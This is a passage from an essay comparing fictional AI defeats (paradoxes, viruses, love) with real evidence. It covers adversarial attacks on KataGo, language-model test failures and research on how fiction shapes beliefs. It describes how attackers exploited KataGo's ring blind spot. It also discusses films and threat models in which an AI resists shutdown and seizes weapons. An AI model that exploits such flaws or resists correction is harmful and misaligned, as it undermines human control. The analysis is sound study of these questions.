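The repairs did make attacks harder. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. After the nine rounds, KataGo could also beat all the earlier attackers most of the time, but a new attack still worked.

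Most of the new attacks were the old one with a larger ring, or a ring around a different arrangement of stones. These differences hardly matter to people, and a strong player can easily teach a novice to avoid all these attacks. KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that trains only by playing itself may rarely encounter a ring in danger.

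One new attack worked without a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position stopped it from taking one back. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, but only when KataGo examined few positions.

This is the best real evidence that a superior machine can have one hidden flaw that ruins it. The flaw remained for almost a year and a half after Wu started trying to remove it, whereas the machines in films have only minutes. But KataGo is a very limited opponent. It can't read an article about the cyclic attack, and after losing 14 games to Pelrine it would play the next one in the same way. The Entity in *Mission: Impossible* could change its methods after one defeat, or train attack programs against itself before anybody else did. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds suggest that such training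 might not find every flaw, but human opponents would then have to find one that the machine had missed.

### The world's best player gets a two-stone start

People have also beaten KataGo by playing good Go. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, won a three-game match against it 2–1. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game. By the usual estimates, this put him about 18 points ahead before KataGo moved. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds.

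Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he set out to protect his lead and chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early. KataGo also had to stop calculating while he was thinking. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the last by 11.5, again by avoiding big fights.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had done that more than three years earlier, and without a handicap. Shin's win was still impressive, because KataGo had usually overwhelmed professionals who started with two stones. But Shin needed a head start to win by skill, while Pelrine, a much weaker player, could use a trick to beat a program related to KataGo even after giving it nine stones. They faced different versions of KataGo, which has had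 years of training since Pelrine's games, so the trick might not work as well today.

### Easy questions for general models

KataGo's flaw involves one shape on a Go board. Language models, most of which can now also read images, can go wrong in far more ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people can answer. One task is to name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. Another is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

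The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Some drop is inevitable because small error rates add up. A model with a 97% chance of getting each of four separate questions right will get all four right only about 89% of the time (0.97^4). *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score for consistency was 92.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the smaller, faster models did far worse, and one scored less than 20%.

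An original question qualified only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries and the failure looked absurd, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy ones. The exam resembles Spock's televised predictions in that somebody has already picked out the embarrassing cases. The same models would probably make fewer mistakes on everyday questions. A task also counted as "easy" if a majority of people could do it, so some people might fail it too.

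Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. So vision was a sensible choice for the machines' weakness in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*.

But these mistakes would be hard to exploit. The cyclic attack worked because KataGo made the same blunder in almost every game. The five best models in the exam scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could do the tasks but occasionally made mistakes. Someone holding up a neon sign to confuse such a machine couldn't rely on it making a mistake at that moment.

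## Whether people take such beliefs from fiction

Viewers of *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* might come away with a vague belief that people will always find some trick a machine can't handle, even if hardly any of them conclude that a pug can stop an army of robots. To find out, researchers would have to ask viewers whether they expect people to win, but they have mostly asked other things, such as whether viewers like robots or support AI research.

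### How a story could change what people believe

In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner proposed cultivation theory, which holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to think the real world resembles the one on screen. The best-known example is crime. Television shows far more violence than most people ever experience, and heavy viewers tend to be more afraid of becoming victims. The belief comes from what the programmes have in common, so no single programme has to persuade anyone.

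The effect is small. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021) combined five decades of studies and found an average correlation of about 0.1 between how much television people watch and how closely their beliefs match what it shows. The two therefore share about 1% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation. Television may not cause all of this overlap, since people who live on a dangerous street have good reason both to believe the world is dangerous and to stay in and watch television.

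If cultivation works, repeated defeat plots could make viewers more confident that people would beat a hostile AI. In Boyd's count, the machine loses in about 80% of the films that have a threatening one. The same films could also make viewers more afraid of AI, because the machine is a threat in all of them. A pollster who asks only whether people support AI can't separate these two effects.

A single story might also persuade people who get lost in it, an experience psychologists call transportation. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The most absorbed readers agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Calling the story fiction rather than fact made little difference. Absorbed readers may not stop to argue with what they read,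 but people who already fear psychiatric patients may also find such a story more gripping.

*Learning misinformation from fictional sources* suggests that being absorbed in a story could make readers either more or less likely to learn false facts from it. Absorbed readers may be less able to use what they already know, and so overlook mistakes. Or they may concentrate on the plot and not take in minor details, including false ones. But the idea that emotion, creativity or paradox can defeat an AI is not a minor detail in these stories, because the ending depends on it.

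### Learning the wrong ocean

Psychologists know most about how people pick up simple facts from stories. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories containing both correct and incorrect claims about the real world, then take a general knowledge test. The readers used both kinds in their answers, especially if they had read the stories more than once. They were aware of using the stories, but reading them also made people more likely to believe that they had already known the answers, even wrong answers that people who hadn't read the stories rarely gave.

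*Credible narrators and misinformed readers* describes a similar experiment, in which 72 students each read two stories containing 24 facts. In one story, a character wants to cross the world's largest ocean. Some students read that this was the Pacific, some that it was the Atlantic, and some didn't see a name. Every student saw eight facts stated correctly, eight stated incorrectly and eight mentioned without the answer. After each story, they spent five minutes putting numbers or letters in order, so that the story was no longer fresh in their minds. Then they answered 52 questions, with instructions to leave a blank rather than guess.

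| What the story contained | Correct answers | Answers matching the false fact |
|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 51% | 4% |
| No answer | 31% | 5% |
| A false fact | 21% | 37% |

After reading a false fact in a story, the students gave the correct answer about 10 percentage points less often and that particular wrong answer about 32 points more often. If all the lost correct answers turned into the false one, the story replaced about a third of the answers that would have been right and about a third of the others. So students who knew the answer were apparently no less likely to be misled than those who didn't.

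Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, tested people's knowledge two weeks before they read stories containing factual errors, such as Benjamin Franklin inventing the light bulb. Afterwards, people repeated such errors even about facts they had earlier got right with the highest confidence, and the effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

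Warning readers that a story may contain errors doesn't seem to help much. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students who received a warning relied on the stories as much as students who didn't. Students did better, though not perfectly, when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error.

Readers don't believe everything they read in fiction. The 72 students in the experiment repeated 41% of the false facts from a reliable narrator and 32% of those from a forgetful, careless one. The communication researcher Bartsch describes learning from fiction as a mixture of trust and vigilance. Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014), in *Amazing Stories*, found that people used less misinformation from stories with unrealistic settings than from realistic ones. A story set on a planet run by 200,000 androids should therefore mislead people less than a hospital drama would.

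These experiments differ greatly from a defeat plot, because the false facts were stated plainly and each test question had one right answer. No character in *Alphaville* announces that real computers will fail because they can't love, so a viewer has to work out the premise from the plot and then apply it to real machines. Many viewers may never do that, but those who do may find the belief harder to notice and reject because no one stated it.

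### A friendly robot and a list of films

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two 2012 films in full. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who interview a man with a time machine.

Students who had watched the robot film said they had a clearer idea of how robots could help elderly people. The difference was one point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large two weeks later. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one question asked whether they could name several chores that such a robot could do, and the film had just shown them a robot doing some.

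The film didn't make the students noticeably more willing to use a care robot. The difference was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point. With about 28 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, of about three quarters of a standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores) or more.

Appel and colleagues do report an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of care robots were more likely to feel that such robots fitted their own principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But only the film was randomly assigned, so students who already liked the idea of a robot carer may have given favourable answers to all the questions. The researchers also suggest that a clearer idea of the technology puts some people off, and that a film in which people create a dangerous machine out of pride might have had a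 more negative effect.

In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) covered more films by asking people which ones they had already seen. They gave 287 people a list of 12 robot films and a questionnaire about their attitudes to robots. They recruited 132 of them in 2010 at Secret Cinema, a London event where people buy tickets without knowing what the film is and come in costume. The others answered online.

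People who had seen more of the films had more positive attitudes to robots. The correlation was 0.28, so the two shared about 8% of their variation. *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, which all have sympathetic robots, were also individually linked to attitudes, though weakly. *The Terminator*, *2001* and the other films with menacing machines were not.

Riek and colleagues wonder whether seeing robots in films makes people more comfortable with them, just as contact between groups of people sometimes reduces prejudice. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that people who like technology watch more films about it. Secret Cinema customers who agree to fill in a form on their way to see a robot are probably an extreme example of such people.

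### Killer robots, farm robots and uploaded minds

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". The campaigners' opponents accuse them of exploiting fears that come from films. Paul Scharre, who told the story of the Marines and the cardboard box, asks whether people would fear such weapons if science fiction had not prepared them to, in a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank.

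The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and summarised the results on the website Good Authority. They examined whether the phrase "killer robots" increased opposition to autonomous weapons. They also asked people which science fiction films they had seen, putting this question to half of them before asking their opinion of the weapons and to the other half afterwards. Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the whole sample. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the phrase made no difference, and concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever they are called.

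People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, particularly when the questions about films came first. Since Carpenter and Young controlled the order, this is some evidence that thinking about the films affects fans' opinions. But the order mattered only among the most devoted fans, and researchers who compare enough subgroups will find a difference in one of them by chance.

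For AI in general, the best survey is by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn to see whose opinions had changed. Watching more science fiction didn't predict a change in support for AI in either direction. Each step up in viewing went with a change of 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 4, well within the margin of error.

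Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day, estimated support was 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for those who hardly watched any. But among regular viewers, support was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues and 2.65 for those who rarely did.

Brewer and colleagues think news reports, which were mostly favourable to AI, helped fans dismiss the menacing machines, while fans may have dwelt on those machines in conversation. The researchers had predicted the result for news but not the one for conversation. All the combinations they tested explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support, so neither result should carry much weight.

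Brewer and colleagues also asked people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought of AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction. *The Terminator* and its computer, Skynet, came up 35 times, *I, Robot* or its star Will Smith 15 times, and HAL or *2001* ten times. Fifty-six people said that AI would take over or end the world. None of the common answers that the researchers listed was about people defeating an AI.

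An experiment from 2021 combined pictures with short texts about AI. People were least supportive of AI when they saw menacing machines, such as Skynet or the *Avengers* villain Ultron, and read that AI was dangerous. They were most supportive when they saw friendly robots and read about benefits. The results suggest that menacing images and words reinforce each other, but the pictures didn't show the machines being defeated, so the experiment didn't test the effect of stories in which AI loses.

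Other surveys have found that science fiction fans are more enthusiastic about technology. In February 2024, one survey asked 1,015 Americans about two technologies that exist only in fiction: uploading a human mind to a computer, and terraforming, or making another planet habitable. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for mind uploading was about 0.9 points higher among people who watched science fiction nearly every day than among those who hardly watched any. For terraforming, the gap was about half a point. Absorption accounted for nearly all of the link between watching science fiction and supporting terraforming, but little of the link for mind uploading. People who followed science and technology news closely also tended to support both technologies more.

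Bingaman and Tellesen (2025), in *The Future of Farming*, found that Californians who watched a lot of science fiction were also more favourable to AI in agriculture. This doesn't have to conflict with the results on autonomous weapons, since a person can support robots that harvest crops and still oppose robots that choose targets. Science fiction also includes both *Wall-E* and *The Terminator*, so the amount someone watches is a poor guide to which robots they have in mind.

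None of these studies varies how the machine is defeated or measures whether viewers would expect people to defeat a real one. A fan might oppose autonomous weapons, support AI on farms and feel sure that someone like Captain Kirk would stop any AI that caused trouble, but these surveys would record only the first two opinions.

### Two presidents at the cinema

In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Drezner argues that experts and the public turn to films when they discuss AI disasters because there have been so few real examples. Two American presidents seem to have done this.

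The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story of Ronald Reagan and *WarGames* in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later, at a meeting with officials and members of Congress, he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about computer break-ins. A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

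According to Kaplan, the film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer security expert at the RAND Corporation, who told them that an outsider really might get in. Reagan therefore learned something true from fiction, and he checked it with somebody who knew. Yudkowsky allowed for such cases when he accepted that an author's choices can count a little as testimony.

Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in 2023. When he signed an executive order on AI that October, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if the president hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden's staff had been working on AI policy for months, and he had met the heads of leading AI companies before the film came out. He had also seen AI-generated fake images of himself. The film may have added to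 his concern, but Reed didn't claim that it caused the order.

Both presidents came away alarmed rather than complacent, but neither case is a good test of how seeing an AI defeated affects viewers. Reagan asked about the break-in near the beginning of *WarGames*, not about the ending, in which the computer stops trying to launch missiles. The film Biden watched ends with the Entity still at large, and the sequel in which it is defeated opened four months after he left office.

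We also know about these film screenings because presidents gave orders after them. If another president watched a film in which a computer loses, felt reassured and did nothing, no journalist would have had a reason to ask which film he had seen at Camp David.

### Pride in being human

People might believe that machines lack something essential even without seeing films about them. In 1843, about half a century before the first cinema audiences, Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. In 1950 Turing suspected that some opposition to thinking machines came from a wish to believe that people are superior to the rest of creation.

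The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found evidence of something similar in "The AI Effect" (2023). They had some people read about recent advances in AI and others read about an unrelated subject, such as the remarkable abilities of trees. Those who read about AI then rated qualities that people generally think AI lacks, such as love, morality and a sense of humour, as more essential to being human. Reading about AI's progress was enough to produce this effect, without a story in which love wins.

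People also defend human creativity when they judge art. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people pictures that were all made by AI, but randomly labelled some as human-made. People liked the pictures with the human label more and found them more beautiful and profound. In "Defending Humankind" (2023), Millet and colleagues found a similar bias, which was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

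These experiments don't rule out the influence of films. The participants had grown up with *Star Trek* and *The Terminator*, which may be partly why they considered love and creativity uniquely human. People might also prefer a human painter because they admire effort. And someone can think a trait is essential to being human without thinking it would help in a fight with a computer. Detective Spooner in *I, Robot* believes that only people can write symphonies, but he uses a gun to fight robots.

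The experiments do show that a link between watching such films and believing in human superiority would be hard to interpret, because people who are proud of human creativity may enjoy watching it win.

### What the public expects

Polls don't find the relaxed public that we might expect if defeat plots had made people complacent. In "Scary Robots", Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) described four common hopes and four common fears about AI to 1,078 people in Britain. The hopes included longer lives and more leisure, and the fears included AI replacing people or rising up against them. Only two of the four hopes, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, and none of the fears, produced more excitement than concern.

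In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults published in September 2025, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. About half thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and a similar share thought the same about forming meaningful relationships. In stories about defeating an AI, people usually win through creativity or love, but these respondents seem to think AI could damage both.

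Worry doesn't rule out complacency, however. Someone can dread a war and still be sure of winning it. People may also worry about losing their jobs or their privacy without believing that a machine could ever outwit humanity. To detect the belief that people always win, pollsters would have to ask about it.

The surveys Anthropic published in October 2026 as "The AI expectations gap" came a little closer to addressing this question. In August, Anthropic had asked its own staff and a sample of American adults what they expected of AI. Of the staff who responded, 91% thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve. Their agreement about current abilities is surprising if the public had learned from films that machines are hopelessly limited,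 although the public's lower expectation of a discovery resembles the premise that a machine cannot create.

The staff are also an unusual group to compare with the public. They see new models early, which should make them better informed, but people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply to Anthropic. The survey also counts a person who thinks a Nobel-level discovery will take until 2035 as a no, even though that person believes machines can be original.

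### The missing experiment

A direct test would give people versions of the same story that differ only in the last scene. Suppose a computer runs a city's power and water and locks out its operators. An engineer, Maria, could leave the city but goes back for her brother.

| Group | Ending |
|---|---|
| Love | The computer assumes that Maria will save herself. It leaves her route unguarded, and she shuts it down |
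| Engineering | The computer expects her to come back, but she shuts it down with a safety switch that her team has tested for years |
| Machine wins | The computer expects her to come back, has disabled the switch and keeps control |
| No computer | A different story of the same length, about a flood |

Afterwards, everyone estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that people could regain control of a hostile AI more capable than any human. They also judge whether such an AI could predict what someone would do for love, and say how worried they are about AI. Researchers should keep these answers separate, because a story might make people both more worried about AI and more confident of regaining control. They should also repeat the questions two weeks later, in what looks like an unrelated survey, so that people don't just give the answers they think fit the story.

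People win in both the love and engineering endings, but they win because of the machine's mental weakness only in the love ending, so comparing the two tests the effect of that premise. Comparing the engineering ending with the one in which the machine wins tests whether a human win is reassuring regardless of its cause. The flood story is the baseline.

The groups need to be large enough to detect a small effect, of 0.2 standard deviations. If people's estimates typically vary by 25 percentage points, that would be a difference of 5 points. The number of people needed in each group is about

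2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Four groups would need about 1,570 people. If a fifth dropped out before the second survey, the study would have to start with about 1,960. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across three comparisons would raise the requirement to about 520 people per group. An experiment the size of Appel and colleagues' would have only about a one in nine chance of detecting an effect this small.

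If two groups of 392 people read different endings and gave the same average answer, the margin of error would be about 0.14 standard deviations, which would rule out all but a very small effect of that story. The researchers would still need to test several stories, because readers of that one might dislike Maria or guess the ending.

Reading one short story is also very different from watching films over a lifetime. Marsh and colleagues found that repeated reading strengthened a story's effect, and cultivation depends on repetition, so a better version would give each person ten stories with the same kind of ending over several weeks. It would still underestimate the effect if people had already absorbed the lesson. Researchers will struggle to find adults who have never seen a fictional machine lose, and even the group that reads about the flood will include people who have watched Captain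 Kirk destroy a computer by arguing with it.

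## What the cases share, where they differ, and why writers choose these endings

Nobody has run that experiment, so we don't know how many viewers believe the premises. We can more easily judge how accurate each premise is.

| Story | Means of defeat | Premise | What is true in it | What the evidence contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I, Mudd", "The Monkey Wrench" | A statement like the liar paradox | A machine cannot get past a contradiction | One input can tie up a badly designed machine | Ordinary software and language models carry on |
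| "Liar!" | A law that forbids every option | Conflicting goals paralyse a machine | Incompatible orders can have terrible results | A program can pick the least bad option |
| *Alphaville* | Love, poetry and a riddle about time | A machine cannot understand what it cannot feel | Many people would rather confide in a person | Language models beat people on tests of emotional understanding |
| *Star Trek*'s Kirk and Spock | A hunch or a bluff | Intuition succeeds where calculation fails | Experts often see a good move at once | Programs have learned to do the same in Go, and to bluff at poker |
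| *I, Robot* | A dead man's plan and a robot with a heart | A machine cannot create | Language models keep returning to the same few ideas | AI has found new mathematics |
| *WarGames* | Noughts and crosses | A machine that sees war cannot be won will stop | Both sides can lose a nuclear war | Models often escalated in wargames, and some launched when launching meant winning |
| *Independence Day*, *The Final Reckoning* | A virus or poison pill | People can find and use one fatal flaw first | A shared flaw can stop millions of computers | Software has copies and backups, and AI is now good at hacking |
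| *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* | A pug | A confusing sight makes a robot break down | Odd inputs fool programs that interpret images | The program gives a wrong answer and keeps running |

Most of these machines fail completely and all at once, while real AI systems usually fail in smaller ways. A chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash can answer the next question correctly, and KataGo began each new game as strong as it was before losing the last one.

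Some premises were fair descriptions of computers when the stories appeared. *Star Trek (1966-69)*, an essay on how the series portrays computers, describes the *Enterprise*'s computer as a mainframe, a single shared machine that does only what its programmers told it to do. Real computers of the 1960s were much like that, and none of them could have understood why Natacha was crying in *Alphaville*. The writers went wrong when they imagined a far more powerful machine but kept one of the old limits. Alpha 60 can plan the life of a whole city, which no computer could do in 1965, but it understands tears no better than the computers of that time did. Godard does not explain why one ability improved so much and the other not at all.

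Other premises were always doubtful, because they confuse having a feeling with understanding or using it. People have always been able to exploit affection they didn't share. Detective Spooner's test in *I, Robot* has a similar fault, since a symphony could be good whether or not its composer had an inner life.

The virus, the pug and Lanning's plot against VIKI come closer to real weaknesses, but the stories attribute those weaknesses to the wrong cause. The cause matters because it determines when a trick will stop working. The Marines beat the person detector because it had been trained only on people walking, so whether their next idea works depends partly on what the developers have trained it on since. Someone who credits the Marines' success to human creativity would expect the next idea to work too.

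Critics can make the same mistake about the stories. *Star Trek (1966-69)* attributes M-5's downfall in "The Ultimate Computer" to its literal-mindedness and lack of intuition. But Kirk beat M-5 with an argument about murder. M-5 followed the argument correctly, and accepted the conclusion because its inventor had given it a conscience. Kirk's intuition mattered only afterwards, when he bet that the opposing commander would hold his fire.

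### Why the machine needs a weakness

A writer who wants a frightening machine makes it cleverer than everyone else, and then has to find a way for it to lose. In the e-book chapter *Not Built to Think About AI*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute on AI risk, explains that a story works better if either side could plausibly win. *The Lord of the Rings*, for example, would have sold fewer copies if Frodo had dropped the ring into the volcano from the back of a giant eagle.

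One solution is to make the machine less clever than it is supposed to be. Muehlhauser complains that the robots in the *Terminator* films seem to enjoy throwing people into walls when they could break their necks. The pseudonymous writer skluug observes on the Effective Altruism Forum that the films barely portray superior intelligence, probably because there would be no film if people didn't stand a chance.

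The other solution is to give the machine a blind spot, which lets it remain brilliant until the last scene. A blind spot also suits a small cast, because a captain can exploit it with one sentence, while a realistic defence might take hundreds of engineers several years.

The machine's blind spot also has to suit the story's theme. In "The Ultimate Computer", Kirk is afraid that M-5 will take his job, a worry that *Star Trek (1966-69)* traces to the office comedy *Desk Set* (1957). If the crew had blown M-5 up, Kirk would have kept his job without showing that he deserved it, so the machine has to lose to something that makes a human captain worth having.

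Paradoxes probably also appealed to television writers because they were quick and cheap to film. An episode of the original *Star Trek* lasted about 50 minutes and usually had to leave the *Enterprise* ready for another adventure the following week. A paradox could defeat 200,000 androids in a minute or two with only dialogue and a little smoke. Time and budget don't explain why Dickson used one in a magazine story, though, since a battle there would have cost no more than a conversation.

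None of these reasons requires the writer to believe the premise. Isaac Asimov said so in a 1976 discussion, later published as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll, 1987). He had written dozens of stories to show that people need not fear robots, because sensible designers would build in safeguards. When somebody asked him for the ultimate robot story, he decided he could write it only by getting around those safeguards and making the robots dangerous. Fans sent indignant letters. He replied that he had thought of a dramatic story and "wasn't going to allow my own beliefs to get in the way".

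This weakens the case for treating fiction as evidence of what its author believes. Yudkowsky allowed that a plot might reflect its author's best guess about the future, but a reader who took this story as Asimov's best guess would have concluded the opposite of what he thought.

### The editor who liked humans to win

Sometimes a story expresses its editor's belief. John W. Campbell edited *Astounding Science-Fiction*, later called *Analog*, from 1937 until he died in 1971. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Campbell, John W, Jr* credits him with doing more than any other individual to shape modern American science fiction.

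In 1940 Asimov sold Campbell "Homo Sol", in which a federation of advanced aliens invites humanity to join. The aliens discover that people have turned fairly harmless inventions into weapons and will soon overtake everyone else. *The Homo Sol Trilogy of Isaac Asimov*, a blog post, quotes Asimov's account of the sale from *The Early Asimov* (1972). Campbell asked for two revisions and added paragraphs of his own that made human superiority more obvious. Asimov recalled that Campbell liked people to beat more advanced species through daring, a sense of humour or "a ruthless ability to kill when necessary".

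The attitude made Asimov uncomfortable because it seemed close to racism. He found Campbell's views repugnant but also hated failing to sell a story, so he began to plan stories set in a galaxy where all the intelligent beings were human and nobody had to be superior. This became the setting of his *Foundation* series. The SF Encyclopedia's *Asimov, Isaac* gives the same explanation for the missing aliens.

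Some critics praised Asimov's all-human galaxy as a literary advance, and he suspected that others attributed it to a lack of imagination. He thought such a galaxy very unlikely. Campbell took eight days to reject a sequel to "Homo Sol". The sequel had no conflict between humans and aliens, and Asimov thought this probably hadn't helped its chances.

This is direct evidence that a buyer's taste affected which stories people could read. *The Father of Science Fiction*, an appreciation of Campbell, describes a house style in which humans were usually cleverer than aliens, even aliens with better technology. Someone who read every issue of the magazine would have seen humans beat aliens very often, whatever the writers privately thought of humanity's chances.

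But Campbell's preference concerned aliens, and he was more flexible about machines. He published "The Monkey Wrench", in which the man who outwits the computer probably freezes to death. In 1950 he also published Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", in which computers run the world economy and people are better off for it. Asimov's account doesn't show that Campbell demanded defeats for computers.

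### Colossus: the machine wins

Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) shows what happens when the machine has no blind spot. Charles Forbin builds a computer, Colossus, to control America's nuclear missiles, and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can interfere with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other country. The governments hurriedly restore the link, and Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

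Forbin's team then tries several of the usual weapons. Forbin and a colleague, Cleo Markham, pretend to be lovers so that Colossus will leave them unobserved in the bedroom, where they plot against it and really do fall in love. Programmers try to overload the computer with a doctored test program, much as Harmon does with his sentence in "The Monkey Wrench". The attempt fails, and Colossus has the programmers shot. Technicians start secretly replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes, but Colossus has been watching and detonates two missiles in their silos, killing thousands. It announces that it will rule the world in peace and predicts that Forbin will come to love it, and the film ends with his answer, "Never!"

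In *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), David Pynadath, an AI researcher, finds no fatal flaw in Colossus. He adds that it hardly needs its great intelligence, because it controls the world's missiles and could have done as well by following one rule, to bomb anyone who refuses a demand. He notes that HAL's designers, working on a space programme, gave the astronauts a way to switch it off, while the military designers of Colossus worried so much about Soviet sabotage that they left themselves no way to access it.

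The film's least believable premise is that both superpowers gave a computer control they could never take back. *Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970)*, a critical essay, objects that viewers have to accept this, and also that hardly anyone worried about it. So a film in which the machine wins can also depend on an arbitrary mistake, though here the people make it rather than the machine.

The film also keeps its human theme even though the humans lose. The SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* summarises the film's message as the usual one, that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of nuclear war, than to surrender our freedom to machines. Forbin can affirm this by refusing to love Colossus, although he can't stop it.

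The film, which broke the convention, cost about $2 million and took less than half a million in American cinemas. Pynadath writes that the studio thought it so grim that it held the film back until *2001* succeeded. We can't blame the ending for the poor sales, though. In *Eric Braeden on How Colossus: The Forbin Project First Predicted the Rise of AI*, Weiss reports that Braeden, the film's star, blames a slump in the whole industry, and TCM's *Colossus*, a festival note, adds that the film had no big names. Critics mostly liked it, and it later gained a cult following. James Cameron was a fan, and on the set of *Titanic* he greeted Braeden with the word "Never!" In Cameron's own film *The Terminator*, a computer also seizes the missiles, but a human resistance defeats it.

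D. F. Jones, who wrote the 1966 novel the film was based on, brought back the old device in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974). Forbin smuggles in a mathematical problem that nobody understands, a colleague enters it into the computer, and Colossus breaks down. But the problem came from Mars, and as Colossus fails, it tries to warn Forbin about a threat from space that it was preparing to meet. In the third novel, the Martians arrive to take half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of humanity.

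### Rescued heroes and real risks

Muehlhauser thinks the usual endings do harm. He cites a 1978 study in which participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed sixteen times as many, and that murder was more common than suicide, though suicide was twice as common. He blames the availability heuristic, since accidents and murders are more vivid. He argues that every superhuman AI people have encountered is fictional, so the examples that come to mind are ones in which the heroes find a way to win at the last minute. People therefore consider it incredibly unlikely that an AI could wipe out humanity, but a real one would have no reason to let a team of heroes discover its critical weakness.

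The 1978 study was about real causes of death, so it doesn't show that fictional rescues distort people's estimates in the same way. A film that makes a rescue easy to imagine also makes the attack easy to imagine. When Brewer and colleagues asked Americans what AI brought to mind, takeovers came up often, but human victories weren't among the common answers.

skluug develops this into the best reply to Muehlhauser, although they agree about the danger. People who worry about AI often insist that the real risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, because a real AI would not hate us. But in the films, Skynet attacks because people panic and try to switch it off, which is close to what the worriers actually fear. On this view, the film has already given audiences a reasonable first idea of the problem, and experts waste it by telling them they are being silly.

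skluug also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. After a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, Hollywood released *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, and around the same time American politicians of both parties supported a search for dangerous objects near Earth. Humanity survives in both films, thanks to astronauts with nuclear explosives, and politicians evidently didn't conclude that astronauts would always manage. The real comet may have impressed them more than either film, though, and nobody has yet seen the equivalent happen with a superhuman AI.

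### Doom as a Hollywood plot

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it is the forecasts of disaster that resemble a film. His 2024 article *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI, begins with *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing has a flash of insight in a bar and breaks the German codes minutes later with a team of about six. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, and their methods improved over months. Lee sees the same simplifications in a scenario Bostrom published in 2014, in which one AI reaches a threshold, rapidly redesigns itself and takes over the world.

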